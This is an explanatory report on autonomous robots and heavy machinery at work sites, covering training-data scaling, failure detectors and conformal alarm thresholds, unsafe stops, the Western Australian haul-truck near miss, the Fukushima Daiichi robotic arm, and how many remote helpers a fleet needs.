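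A rough calculation shows that the first figure is about right. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Brian Potter puts the training data of today's biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Goldberg finds both simulation and online video inadequate as sources of training data. Simulation is too inexact for handling objects, where a difference of less than a millimetre can decide whether a gripper drops a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it doesn't provide the precise movements. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says the dexterity of construction workers, plumbers and electricians, among others, has been "very elusive" for robots, and expects the trades to be safe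 from automation for a long time.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but proposes getting there sooner by combining learning with conventional engineering. This would make robots good enough to sell, and they could then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years this way, from machines that have sorted more than 100 million packages.

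Other roboticists expect more from larger datasets. Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data in a debate that *Science Robotics* published alongside Goldberg's article as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). MIT CSAIL reports Tedrake's example of a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As demonstrations accumulated across several tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, a behavior that engineers had previously programmed by hand. On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that real-world robot data is scarce and the tasks endlessly variable, so more data without an underlying structure could produce brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, worried about systems that work "until they suddenly don't".

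Collection has since become much faster. In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist reported that it had 270,000 hours of recordings, about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, which is more than Goldberg's largest dataset contains. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take nearly 1,700 years, although Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* says that robotics is "no longer limited by data".

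Figure says Index, its dataset of human behaviour, grows by about 35 minutes every second, or 2,100 years of data per year, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. At that rate, collecting the 100,000 years would take about 48 years. If the rate doubled annually, it would take less than six.

Much of this new data comes from people wearing or holding recording devices, whereas Goldberg's estimate was for video combined with robot motion commands. Results from Generalist's next model, GEN-1, suggest that this difference matters less than Goldberg assumed. The company announced GEN-1 in April 2026, having trained it on half a million hours of data from people with wearable devices and then on about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 averaged 99 percent success on a set of simple tasks, compared with 64 percent for the previous model and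 19 percent for a model trained without the human data. Generalist says not every task reached this level.

An hour of movement data may also teach a model more or less than an hour of reading. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models did, because physical skills are more complex. But they may need less, because developers can start from a model that can already recognise objects and interpret instructions. Nobody has a good way to determine in advance how the two kinds of data compare.

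For a contractor, where the hours were recorded matters more than the total. Generalist names homes, bakeries, laundromats, warehouses and factories. A person wearing sensors in a laundromat can record a great deal about handling cloth, but that will not help much with wet clay or a half-buried pipe. Those who expect scale to suffice have so far shown that data about ordinary handling can grow very fast. Work-site data could grow too if enough workers wore the devices, but the published totals do not show how much of it exists.

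### How far more data helps in unfamiliar places

A site robot will work in places that were not in its training data, so the most useful experiments measure success in new places. In many of them, error follows a power law, falling by a fixed percentage each time the amount of data doubles. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers that found this pattern in general, but adds that controlled studies are still rare.

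In one study that the review describes, policies trained on demonstrations with handheld grippers succeeded more often in new places as the training data covered more places and objects. Further demonstrations in a place already covered eventually stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90 percent of the time on two tasks in new surroundings. Fifty trowel demonstrations at each of twenty building sites would therefore probably be more useful than a thousand at one site. Travel and permissions for twenty sites would cost more, though, and a single site that changes every week may count as more than one place.

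*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) gives exponents for the number of different objects. Its researchers tested each policy on 16 unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place, 480 trials in all, and measured how far the average score fell short of perfect. For one of two tasks, a power law fitted the results as follows:

shortfall ≈ k · N^(−0.76)

Here N is the number of objects in training and k is a constant. Doubling N cuts the shortfall by about 41 percent. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 21 times as many objects, with a range of 10 to 77 times because the exponent is uncertain. Early gains take few additional objects, but a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time would need two such tenfold reductions to reach 99.9 percent, and the law may not hold that far.

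Experiments that remove part of the training data also show that performance depends on variety. Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds general-purpose robot models, trained its π0.5 model with and without data from robots in many other homes. In tests outside the range of the training data, the full model followed instructions 94 percent of the time, and the model trained without the data from other homes did so 33 percent of the time. Removing web images and text instead lowered the figure to 80 percent.

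In the largest recent test, in September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its humanoid into them to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. Without the Index training, the same robot succeeded in 9 percent. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three tasks elsewhere, according to 腾讯科技. Others in the industry deny that the robot generalises at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

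The success rate rose from 9 to 56 percent, a substantial gain, but somebody would still have to finish or correct the other 44 percent of trials. A building site would be a harder test than a home, since the floor, the lighting and the room may be unfinished.

General models are also starting to need less instruction for each new task. Generalist's GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can attempt a task after a single 3-to-12-second demonstration, without retraining, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, it swept them with a banana. Generalist likens the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do, so a demonstration would help least with skills missing from the training data.

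Companies with little robot data of their own may have trouble making up for it with data from other sources. *UniWAM* (2026) reports training on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without an equal amount of video filmed from people's point of view. The video began to help only at about 1,000 hours of robot data. One operator working eight hours a day would need 125 days to record that much, assuming the robot's motors never overheated. Generalist, however, succeeded with no robot data in its initial training, perhaps because its devices record hand movements more directly than video does.

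*The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats working in many places and working precisely as largely separate problems. Its example is Google DeepMind's RT-2, which learned from web images and text as well as robot data. The model could generalise widely, but its manipulation data still limited its physical skill. A plastering robot would need data from many rooms to work in new ones, and data from many careful strokes to work precisely.

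Companies that sell general models expect their customers to supply some of the training data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets developers upload their own recordings to adapt the company's latest model to their robot and task. The company says this takes much less data than training a model from scratch, but the contractor or machine builder still has to record the job.

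### A million hours for a hundred cases

Ordinary recording is an inefficient way to collect data on rare events. Suppose a trench wall gives way beside an excavator once in 10,000 machine-hours, and developers want 100 recorded cases. On average, they would have to log 1,000,000 machine-hours, which would take about 114 machines running day and night for a year.

Real fleets vary greatly in how long they would need:

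| Fleet | Time to log a million machine-hours |
|---|---|
| 1,000 haul trucks running around the clock | 6 weeks |
| 14 machines, as at the Naruse Dam, running around the clock | 8 years |
| 4 trucks working ten hours a day, as at the Luck Stone quarry | 68 years |
| 1 excavator working 2,000 hours a year | 500 years |

Large mining fleets could record a hundred cases of an event, at least if it occurs in mines. Builders could pool their logs, but a hundred cases is not many. If the cases have to cover day and night on both wet and dry ground, there will be only about 25 for each combination.

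The same million hours would also contain about 100 cases of every other equally rare event, but somebody has to find them, and nobody can watch a million hours of video. Developers therefore program the machine to save the moments around a sudden stop, a jolt or an unusual reading. This misses events that cause none of these, such as a person walking unnoticed close behind the machine.

Staging an event is far quicker. A team that buries dummy pipes and digs them up twice an hour would have its hundred cases in 50 hours. The braking tests with dummy pedestrians worked this way. But the staged cases will resemble one another, since the same crew buries the same few pipes in the same field. Dummy pedestrians also don't stumble or suddenly change direction as real ones do. Some events are too dangerous or expensive to stage at full size, and, as with simulation, developers can only stage events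 they have thought of. Staging also loses the information about how often events occur. If half the recorded scoops hit a pipe, a policy trained on them may dig far too cautiously, as if every second scoop would hit one, unless the developers correct for this in training.

Targeted collection is a compromise between waiting for a rare event and staging it. Developers send machines to places where the event is more common and let it happen by itself. If a trench wall were 50 times more likely to fail in wet sand, collecting there would take 20,000 hours instead of a million. *Teach and Grow* (2026) mentions a more systematic version, in which researchers estimate which features of the surroundings most need additional data. Both versions require the team to know in advance which event it wants to record and what makes that event likely.

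### Learning from interventions

Autonomous machines can also learn from times when they need help. When a person takes over, the machine saves the moments before and the person's corrections. Developers add these to the training data, often with extra weight, then test the retrained policy and send it to the whole fleet. Goldberg calls this cycle a data flywheel. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and people fix the problem, much as remote staff help Waymo's cars.

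The method makes up for a weakness of imitation learning. A policy trained only to copy experts learns only from situations that experts get into. A small error may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it may make a larger mistake. An intervention produces a training example from such a situation. Liu and Liu used a related procedure, DAgger, in simulation, where one policy acted while another with more information supplied the right movement for each position the first reached.

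The log is biased, and more hours do not correct the bias. First, it covers only permitted conditions. Machines barred from working at night record no night-time interventions, so developers who want to add night work must begin again with teleoperation or close supervision. Restrictions after an incident have a similar effect. Since November, Waymo's cars have driven on freeways only with a specialist at the wheel, who will presumably take over before a car reaches the cones.

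The second problem is that such early takeovers prevent anyone from learning what the machine would have done. Suppose a fleet has two accidents and 100 interventions in 10,000 hours. Some of the interventions prevented an accident, and in others the machine was about to correct itself. If each prevented at most one accident, the same fleet without supervision would have had between two and 102. The fleet's log doesn't show which end of that range is closer to the truth, which anyone deciding whether to remove the supervisor needs to know.

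Early takeovers distort training as well. If developers treat every early takeover as a failure, the policy learns to avoid manoeuvres it could have completed. It also gets no practice at escaping from the worse positions that would have followed. Because some supervisors step in sooner than others, the same machine will produce different data depending on who is supervising it.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty about what would have happened without an intervention by replaying the situation in a simulator without the person, although the simulation may differ from reality. They can also let the real machine continue where even the worst outcome would do little harm, such as in an empty field with foam blocks. It would be unethical to wait to see whether an excavator stops beside an occupied trench, so the uncertainty is hardest to reduce where an error could kill someone.

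Human corrections also become rarer as the machines improve. A hundred machines that each need help every ten hours generate ten corrections an hour. When each needs help only every 1,000 hours, the fleet generates one correction every ten hours. *Teach and Grow* notes that existing scaling laws do not directly describe a deployed robot that keeps turning new experience into skills, so developers have little basis for predicting how quickly a fleet will improve at this stage. A site with nobody on call would produce no human corrections. Its machines could record their stalls and collisions, but not what a person would have done instead.

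## How a robot detects trouble, and when stopping is not safe

An operator in the cab usually feels a machine begin to tip or hears a hydraulic hose burst. When the cab is empty and nobody is watching, the machine's software has to detect the problem and choose a response. The usual response is to stop, which is right on most flat, open ground but can be dangerous elsewhere.

### Signs that something is wrong

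The simplest checks concern hardware. The controller confirms that every sensor is sending data and that each reading is within its normal range. It also looks for contradictions, such as tracks that are turning while the robot's position stays the same. Some checks can reveal a problem before a part fails. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operates a 22-metre robotic arm at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) explains that staff monitor the electric current in the joint motors so that they can withdraw the arm before a motor fails. Hardware checks will not detect the error when a camera works properly but its software overlooks a person.

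Lack of progress is another sign of trouble, and Bedrock's excavators use it to recognize when they are stuck and call for help. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for learned policies that uses a vision-language model to check video of the robot for whether the task is advancing. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), Römer, Kobras and colleagues object that such monitors are slow and raise the alarm only after something has visibly gone wrong. A late alarm is acceptable when an excavator is stuck in mud, but not when it is about to hit a gas pipe.

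A monitor can also measure how unfamiliar the robot's input is. Römer and colleagues do this with two neural networks. The first has random, fixed settings, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output on data from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on similar data but differ more on unfamiliar data, so the difference serves as a novelty score. A high score does not always mean danger, since a policy may cope well with a truck in a new colour.

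Disagreement between models is a related warning sign. Developers can train several models separately and compare their outputs, which tend to diverge where the training data was thin. This comparison can miss an error, however, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Another method avoids training several models by having one policy generate several plans for the same moment. Römer and colleagues measure how scattered these plans are, rather than just how far apart they are, because a robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. Two tight clusters are therefore normal, while plans spread in all directions suggest that the policy has no clear solution. Sentinel compares each plan with the one before it, since a robot that switches between passing left and passing right may hit the obstacle.

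Learned failure predictors use recordings of both successful and failed runs, and the failed ones are scarce on work sites. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that computes a risk score from the policy's internal signals at every step. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) adds a network that forecasts the result of a proposed action, so the alarm can come before the robot moves.

Engineers can write some rules by hand, for example that a bucket must never swing over a person. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that monitoring during operation can handle more complex systems than formal proof can, but gives weaker guarantees.

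### Conformal prediction as a rule for asking for help

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the machine stops. Conformal prediction sets that threshold using successful runs.

Suppose a team records n successful digging cycles and notes the highest risk score in each. It then chooses δ, the share of good cycles that it is willing to interrupt, and puts the n scores in order from lowest to highest:

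threshold = the k-th lowest score, where k = (n + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 cycles and δ at 5 percent, k is 95, so the machine stops and requests help whenever its score exceeds the 95th lowest recorded score. If the next good cycle takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between and after the 99 recorded scores. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

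The result holds for any kind of score, and a stricter limit on false alarms only requires more recordings. Calibrating the monitor to a limit of δ false alarms per cycle takes at least (1 − δ)/δ good cycles. For an excavator that completes one cycle a minute, one false alarm every 10 hours is one in 600 cycles, so the team would need at least 599 good cycles, or only about 10 hours of digging.

However, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A broken monitor whose score never rises would satisfy it while missing every failure. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a similar limit on missed failures would require recorded failures, which their method is designed not to need.

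Another version of conformal prediction does limit mistakes when a robot must choose among several options and the team has examples in which the right choice is known. The team sets a score threshold so that the options that pass include the right one at least 95 percent of the time. The robot proceeds if only one option passes and asks a person if several do.

Both versions assume that the calibration data and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no pattern would distinguish old from new. Digging cycles in dry sand are not exchangeable with cycles in wet clay. Rain may raise the score on successful cycles, which produces more false alarms than the team agreed to. A new kind of failure may also leave the score low and go undetected. Recalibrating helps, but somebody first has to let the machine dig in the wet clay and confirm which cycles succeeded.

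### What failure detectors achieved in 2025 and 2026

Römer and colleagues combined two warning signs, unfamiliar input and scattered plans, each added up over a short period. They tested the combination on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. To provoke failures, they changed the objects or their starting positions. The averages show how much the choice of rule matters:

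| Rule for raising the alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |
| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both signs, conformal threshold that varies during the run | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs, one conformal threshold for the whole run | 59% | 13% |

The conformal guarantee does not apply to the sensitive threshold, which produced the best detection rates. The two conformal rules should have kept false alarms between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the setting, but the averages were 16 and 13 percent. Part of the excess probably comes from the altered objects, because the guarantee applies only to unaltered conditions. The researchers also trained and calibrated the novelty score on the same runs, although the guarantee strictly requires separate ones.

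*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real robot arm in conditions that differed more from the calibration data: clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1. With one policy, *SAFE* scored 0.41, while a rule that labelled every run a failure scored 0.73.

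The researchers then trained and calibrated the detector on deliberately altered runs, with added objects and reworded instructions. Its score rose to 0.54, still below that of the constant alarm. With a second policy, the detector reached 0.81, slightly better than the constant alarm's 0.77. The constant alarm scores well mainly because the robot failed so often, in about 58 percent of runs with the first policy, judging by the alarm's score. The detector's scores are also averages over nine sensitivity settings, some of which no sensible team would choose. Even so, a site manager should not assume that a detector calibrated in one place will work in another.

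These were mostly tabletop tasks, and a commercial excavator also has lidar, pressure sensors and hand-written rules. The rates still give a rough idea of how much detectors need to improve. If a detector wrongly flagged 16 percent of good cycles on an excavator that digs once a minute, the machine would stop needlessly about ten times an hour.

### A hundred needless stops for each real one

A much better detector might catch 95 percent of dangerous situations and raise a false alarm only once every 10 hours. If a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 hours, then over 20,000 hours the detector would catch 19 of 20 and raise 2,000 false alarms. A person who responds to an alarm would find real danger less than 1 percent of the time.

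The first and last rows below show a more sensitive and a less sensitive threshold, with invented but plausible rates:

| Dangers caught | False alarms | One missed danger every | Needless stops for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Every hour | 100,000 hours | About 1,000 |
| 95% | Every 10 hours | 20,000 hours | About 100 |
| 80% | Every 100 hours | 5,000 hours | 12 or 13 |

At the middle setting, one excavator working 2,000 hours a year would miss a danger about once in ten years. A fleet of 100 machines running around the clock would miss one roughly every eight days, though not every miss would end in an accident. The fleet would also make ten needless stops an hour, and the people called to check them will get used to finding nothing wrong.

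Adding a second detector helps if it fails for different reasons. Two independent detectors that each catch 95 percent of dangers would together miss one in 400,000 hours, although false alarms would double if either detector could stop the machine. But dust can block a camera and a lidar at the same time. If both detectors miss the same 1 percent of dangers, the pair will miss at least one every 100,000 hours, however good each is by itself. It is often better to use the second detector to slow the machine at the first weak sign of danger, which gives the sensors time to take more readings and disrupts work less than a full stop.

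### Where stopping adds to the danger

For an excavator on level ground, a safe stop means ending the swing, lowering the bucket to the ground, applying the brakes and reporting the fault. Many heavy machines have springs that apply the brakes when power or pressure is lost, so the machine can still brake if other systems have failed.

In some places this standard response makes matters worse:

| Situation | What stopping can cause | A safer response |
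|---|---|---|
| A crane with a suspended load | The load hangs or swings above people | Keep holding it while people leave, then lower it onto clear ground |
| A loaded truck on a wet slope | It slides with its wheels locked | Creep to level ground |
| A machine on the only escape route | Crews cannot get out and an ambulance cannot get in | Move to a passing place |
| A vehicle in a tunnel | It blocks the exit, and a fire on board fills the tunnel with smoke | Drive out or reach a side bay |
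| A robot placing concrete | Concrete hardens in the hose, and a weak joint forms where the pour stopped | Continue to a planned joint, then flush the hose |

Each of the safer responses requires part of the machine to keep working. The truck needs brakes and steering, and the crane must be able to identify clear ground. The machine must also detect that it is in one of these situations, and a fault in its positioning system could prevent that. It is therefore easier to take precautions before the machine enters. A site can require a truck to test its brakes, radio and steering at the tunnel mouth, and can mark places along the route where stopping is acceptable.

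False alarms also do more harm where stopping is unsafe. A needless stop on a wet slope may start the slide that the detector was meant to prevent, whereas on a wide haul road it wastes a few minutes. A single detection threshold for the whole site will probably be wrong for either the slope or the road.

### Carrying on with spare systems

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it goes into a safe state when a part fails, and fail-operational if it can continue the task. A fail-operational machine needs backups, such as a second steering controller, a second power supply or a second way of measuring position.

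The spare often has to last only a few minutes. Suppose a steering controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the truck needs six minutes to reach level ground. An equally reliable spare has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during those six minutes, so the truck would lose all steering on its way to safety about once in 10 million hours.

That figure assumes that the spare was already working and that the two fail independently. A spare that broke last month gives no protection, so the machine has to test its spare regularly. Mud can cover both cameras, and two computers running the same program will make the same error. Spares reduce the number of dangerous stops but add repairs for the mechanics, because a truck with two such controllers will have a fault in one of them every 500 hours instead of every 1,000.

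For a haul truck on a wide, flat road, stopping is usually the better choice because it is simple and there is little to gain from continuing. Spares are easier to justify for cranes and tunnel vehicles. Many machines could instead use what still works to leave the dangerous place slowly, without finishing the job.

### The trucks that drove on

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss at a mine in the state that began with two trucks that had stopped as designed.

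A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the autonomous haulage system broke down, and several vehicles lost contact with the network. Two driverless trucks stopped. Staff believed these trucks had also lost contact and could not resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to board the trucks and drive them manually.

Both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system had put a protective bubble around those vehicles that the trucks could not enter. The trucks were in "exception" mode, waiting for the obstruction to clear. It would have been safe to approach them only if they had been in a different mode, "suspended".

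Meanwhile, staff began deactivating the vehicles that had lost contact. They deactivated the last one just as the operators were about to climb aboard, and the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had lights showing their mode, but the operators did not look at the lights. WorkSafe Western Australia adds that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the hazard, as one would expect after many stops that turned out to be harmless. It also notes that it was unclear what the trucks do in each mode, that staff could override critical safety functions, and that the trucks could not detect a person about to board.

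From the ground, a truck that is waiting looks much like one that is switched off. It may start moving when something happens that the person beside it cannot see, such as a colleague clearing an entry on a screen. Bedrock's excavators stay still only until the area around them is clear, so one could start moving beside a mechanic its sensors fail to detect. A raised bucket can also drop, even with the engine off.

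It is safer to give control to the person approaching the machine. Factory mechanics do this by locking the power switch and keeping the key, so that nobody else can restart the machine. WorkSafe Western Australia told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody would have to approach them.

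### Fukushima Daiichi, where nobody can walk in

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 2011. They still hold at least 880 tons of melted fuel mixed with broken structures, according to PBS's *Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant faces new delay in removing melted fuel debris*. In April 2026 TEPCO measured about 4.7 sieverts an hour inside the Unit 2 reactor, as China Daily (2026) reported. Without treatment, an hour at that level would kill roughly half the people exposed.

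TEPCO planned to start removing debris in late 2021 (The Star, *A robot will soon try to remove melted nuclear fuel*, 2024) but postponed the start three times. The first attempt began in 2024 with a telescopic pipe that had a limited reach. Work stopped when two of the device's four cameras failed (Asia Business Daily, *Japan Fukushima Nuclear Fuel Debris Removal Halted Again Due to Camera Malfunction*). Two trials with the pipe, in autumn 2024 and spring 2025, recovered about 0.9 grams in total (Adnkronos, *15 Years On*, 2026), or about a billionth of the debris.

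The robotic arm now in Unit 2 can reach much further. IRID (2026), the research institute that developed it with TEPCO, says the work began in 2017. The arm weighs 4.6 tons, has 18 axes of movement and enters through an opening that leaves a gap of only 10 to 20 millimetres around it. Most of its documented delays had ordinary mechanical or electrical causes:

- **Cameras.** After the failures in 2024, TEPCO tested the arm's cameras under radiation and could not confirm the resistance their maker had promised. It could not obtain spares either, so it switched to another model. METI, Japan's industry ministry, put the start of work in fiscal 2026, after the change. The new cameras will not survive the whole job, and a remotely controlled manipulator has to replace them along the way.
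- **Ageing parts.** The arm spent so long in testing that some parts deteriorated. TEPCO's *２号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の状況* (2026) reports that engineers replaced them, along with similar parts elsewhere in the arm.
- **A brake that would not release.** In July 2026, with the arm installed but the valve to the reactor containment still closed, one joint would not move. A permanent magnet holds the joint's brake when the power is off, and an electromagnet has to cancel its pull before the joint can turn. Extra voltage and shaking did not free it. Engineers had replaced that drive unit during maintenance, and it had passed its tests afterwards.

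The brake was meant to hold the arm still if power failed, and it did, but then nobody could release it. A mechanic with a spanner could reach a similar fault on an excavator, whereas TEPCO had to investigate through cameras with the manipulator and review its whole schedule.

The arm entered the containment on 2 October 2026, after four postponements, according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). TEPCO planned to spend three to four months clearing obstacles and surveying, then collect a few grams of debris by the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm first has to cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water.

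TEPCO has planned how to withdraw the arm, because a safe stop inside the containment could leave it there permanently. Whenever the arm has to stay inside, operators keep it straight so it is easier to pull out. If every camera fails, they can still withdraw it using its control program and a virtual model of the surroundings, a method they confirmed in tests. If the tip jams, they will cut it off and recover the rest, which would end the investigation. If the whole arm gets stuck, TEPCO would consider cutting it away, but warns that this would take a long time.

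Although nobody is in the work area, people are heavily involved throughout, so the arm is almost the opposite of zero-human operation. Operators watch camera images and the virtual model while they run movement programs that engineers tested repeatedly in a full-size copy of the opening. A quarry has none of the radiation, but a jammed brake there would be just as hard to fix if nobody were on call.

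TEPCO has moved the start of larger-scale removal at Unit 3 from the early 2030s to fiscal 2037 at the earliest, because preparations such as demolishing an adjacent building will take 12 to 15 years, according to The Japan Times. Even looking inside Unit 3 is difficult because the only usable opening is about 140 millimetres wide. The company therefore turned to very small drones, described in its *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026).

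The Japanese government and TEPCO also want robots that control themselves. They plan to form a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss how to use the robots, and the industry ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen, according to *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. Better software might help such an arm work around a pipe missing from the drawings, but it would not free a stuck brake, so each robot will still need a tested way out or a second robot that can fetch it.

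## How many people a fleet needs on call

A machine that has stopped and called for help stands idle until somebody answers. The number of people a fleet needs on call depends on how often its machines call, how long each call takes, and what the helper has to do. The type of help matters because one person can advise dozens of machines in an hour but can steer only one at a time.

### Watching, advising and steering

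| Form of help | What the person sees | What the person decides | How quickly the person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | Live pictures and readings, mostly of normal work | Whether something is wrong | Within seconds, often with no prompt |
| Remote assistance | A question from the machine, with images | The answer, such as whether a path is clear | Within seconds or minutes, while the machine keeps itself safe |
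| Teleoperation | Live video of the whole movement | Every movement | Within a fraction of a second, over and over |

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. All seven use remote assistance. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at the truck company Aurora can advise a truck about an unusual road closure, for example, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. Tesla wrote to Markey that its staff may also drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

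Remote advice comes too late to prevent a collision. When a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, the car had already braked by itself. The remote agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The student reported minor injuries.

Advice to a machine also has to be unambiguous. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) calls for a formal way to give vehicles guidance they can interpret safely. On a building site with three piles, for example, "go around the pile" doesn't specify which one.

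Teleoperation saves the least labour. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates replacing 250 truck drivers with 125 remote drivers, who can switch between trucks because each truck stands still between trips. Excavators that dig all day have few such gaps, so they would need nearly one operator each.

### Delay and lost connections

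A teleoperator sees the site after a delay, and the machine receives the operator's commands after a further delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for its overseas centres, in the Philippines. If someone drove a haul truck remotely over the American link at 40 kilometres an hour, the truck would travel more than three metres during the round-trip delay of about 300 milliseconds, not counting the operator's reaction time.

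*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. A fraction of a second hardly matters if the machine is standing still and the scene is not changing. It matters more if a worker may have walked into the proposed path since the remote helper last saw it, so the machine has to check the path again before it moves.

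Waymo says the network route affects delay more than distance does, while Markey's office points to the longer delay from the Philippines. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines, so distance accounts for at least half of the extra delay. Distance is a minor factor within one country. The 400 kilometres between the Naruse Dam and its control room add about two milliseconds each way, and a weak radio link on the site can easily add more.

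Delays can also be much longer than average. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500.

If the connection fails completely, the machine has to operate without human help. The companies told Markey that their vehicles then pull over or come to a safe state. On 31 March 2026, however, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China, and that local police blamed a "system failure". Some stood on elevated roads, with passengers trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

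Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan had probably lost their link to the company's central system (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). If so, more remote staff would not have helped, because they could not have connected to the cars. A work site therefore also needs someone who can get to a stranded machine in person.

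### A queue of forty machines

If 40 machines each need help once an hour and each call takes three minutes, they create 120 minutes of work an hour. That is enough to keep two helpers busy all the time, which queueing theorists call a load of two.

Two helpers would not be enough, because calls arrive at irregular times. Time that a helper spends waiting for the next call is lost, and the helper cannot make it up when three calls arrive together. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out the effect for telephone exchanges in 1917. With a load a and c helpers, the Erlang C formula is:

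chance that a call waits = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) · c/(c − a)

For a load of two and four helpers, X is 1.33 and the other terms add up to 6.33, so the chance is 1.33 divided by 7.67, or about 17 percent.

| Helpers on duty | Calls that have to wait | Average wait for those calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The queue keeps growing | No limit |
| 3 | 44% | 3 minutes |
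| 4 | 17% | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 6% | 1 minute |
| 6 | 2% | 45 seconds |

Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes about 17 full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. That is still far fewer than the roughly 168 drivers the same 40 machines would need.

The formula assumes that calls are independent, meaning that a call from one machine does not make a call from another more likely. On a work site, many problems affect several machines at once. Rain softens the ground under all of them, a failed radio mast disconnects everything within its range, and a faulty software update puts the same error into every machine.

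If a storm multiplies the calls by ten, the load rises to 20. Four helpers can answer 80 calls an hour, but 400 an hour come in at first, so a queue builds. It levels off because there are only 40 machines, and a waiting machine does not call again. Within about half an hour, roughly eight machines would be working and four getting help, while the other 28 waited about 20 minutes each. To keep waits as short as on a dry day, the site could run only four of its 40 machines.

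Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless vehicles when requests come in batches. If a mast failure stops 20 machines at once and each needs three minutes of help after the link is back, four helpers need 15 minutes to help them all. With 40 machines, they would need 30 minutes, or the site would need eight helpers to finish in 15.

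Operators can also limit the number of calls. Zoox said in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service. A mine could similarly park some of its trucks when rain is forecast.

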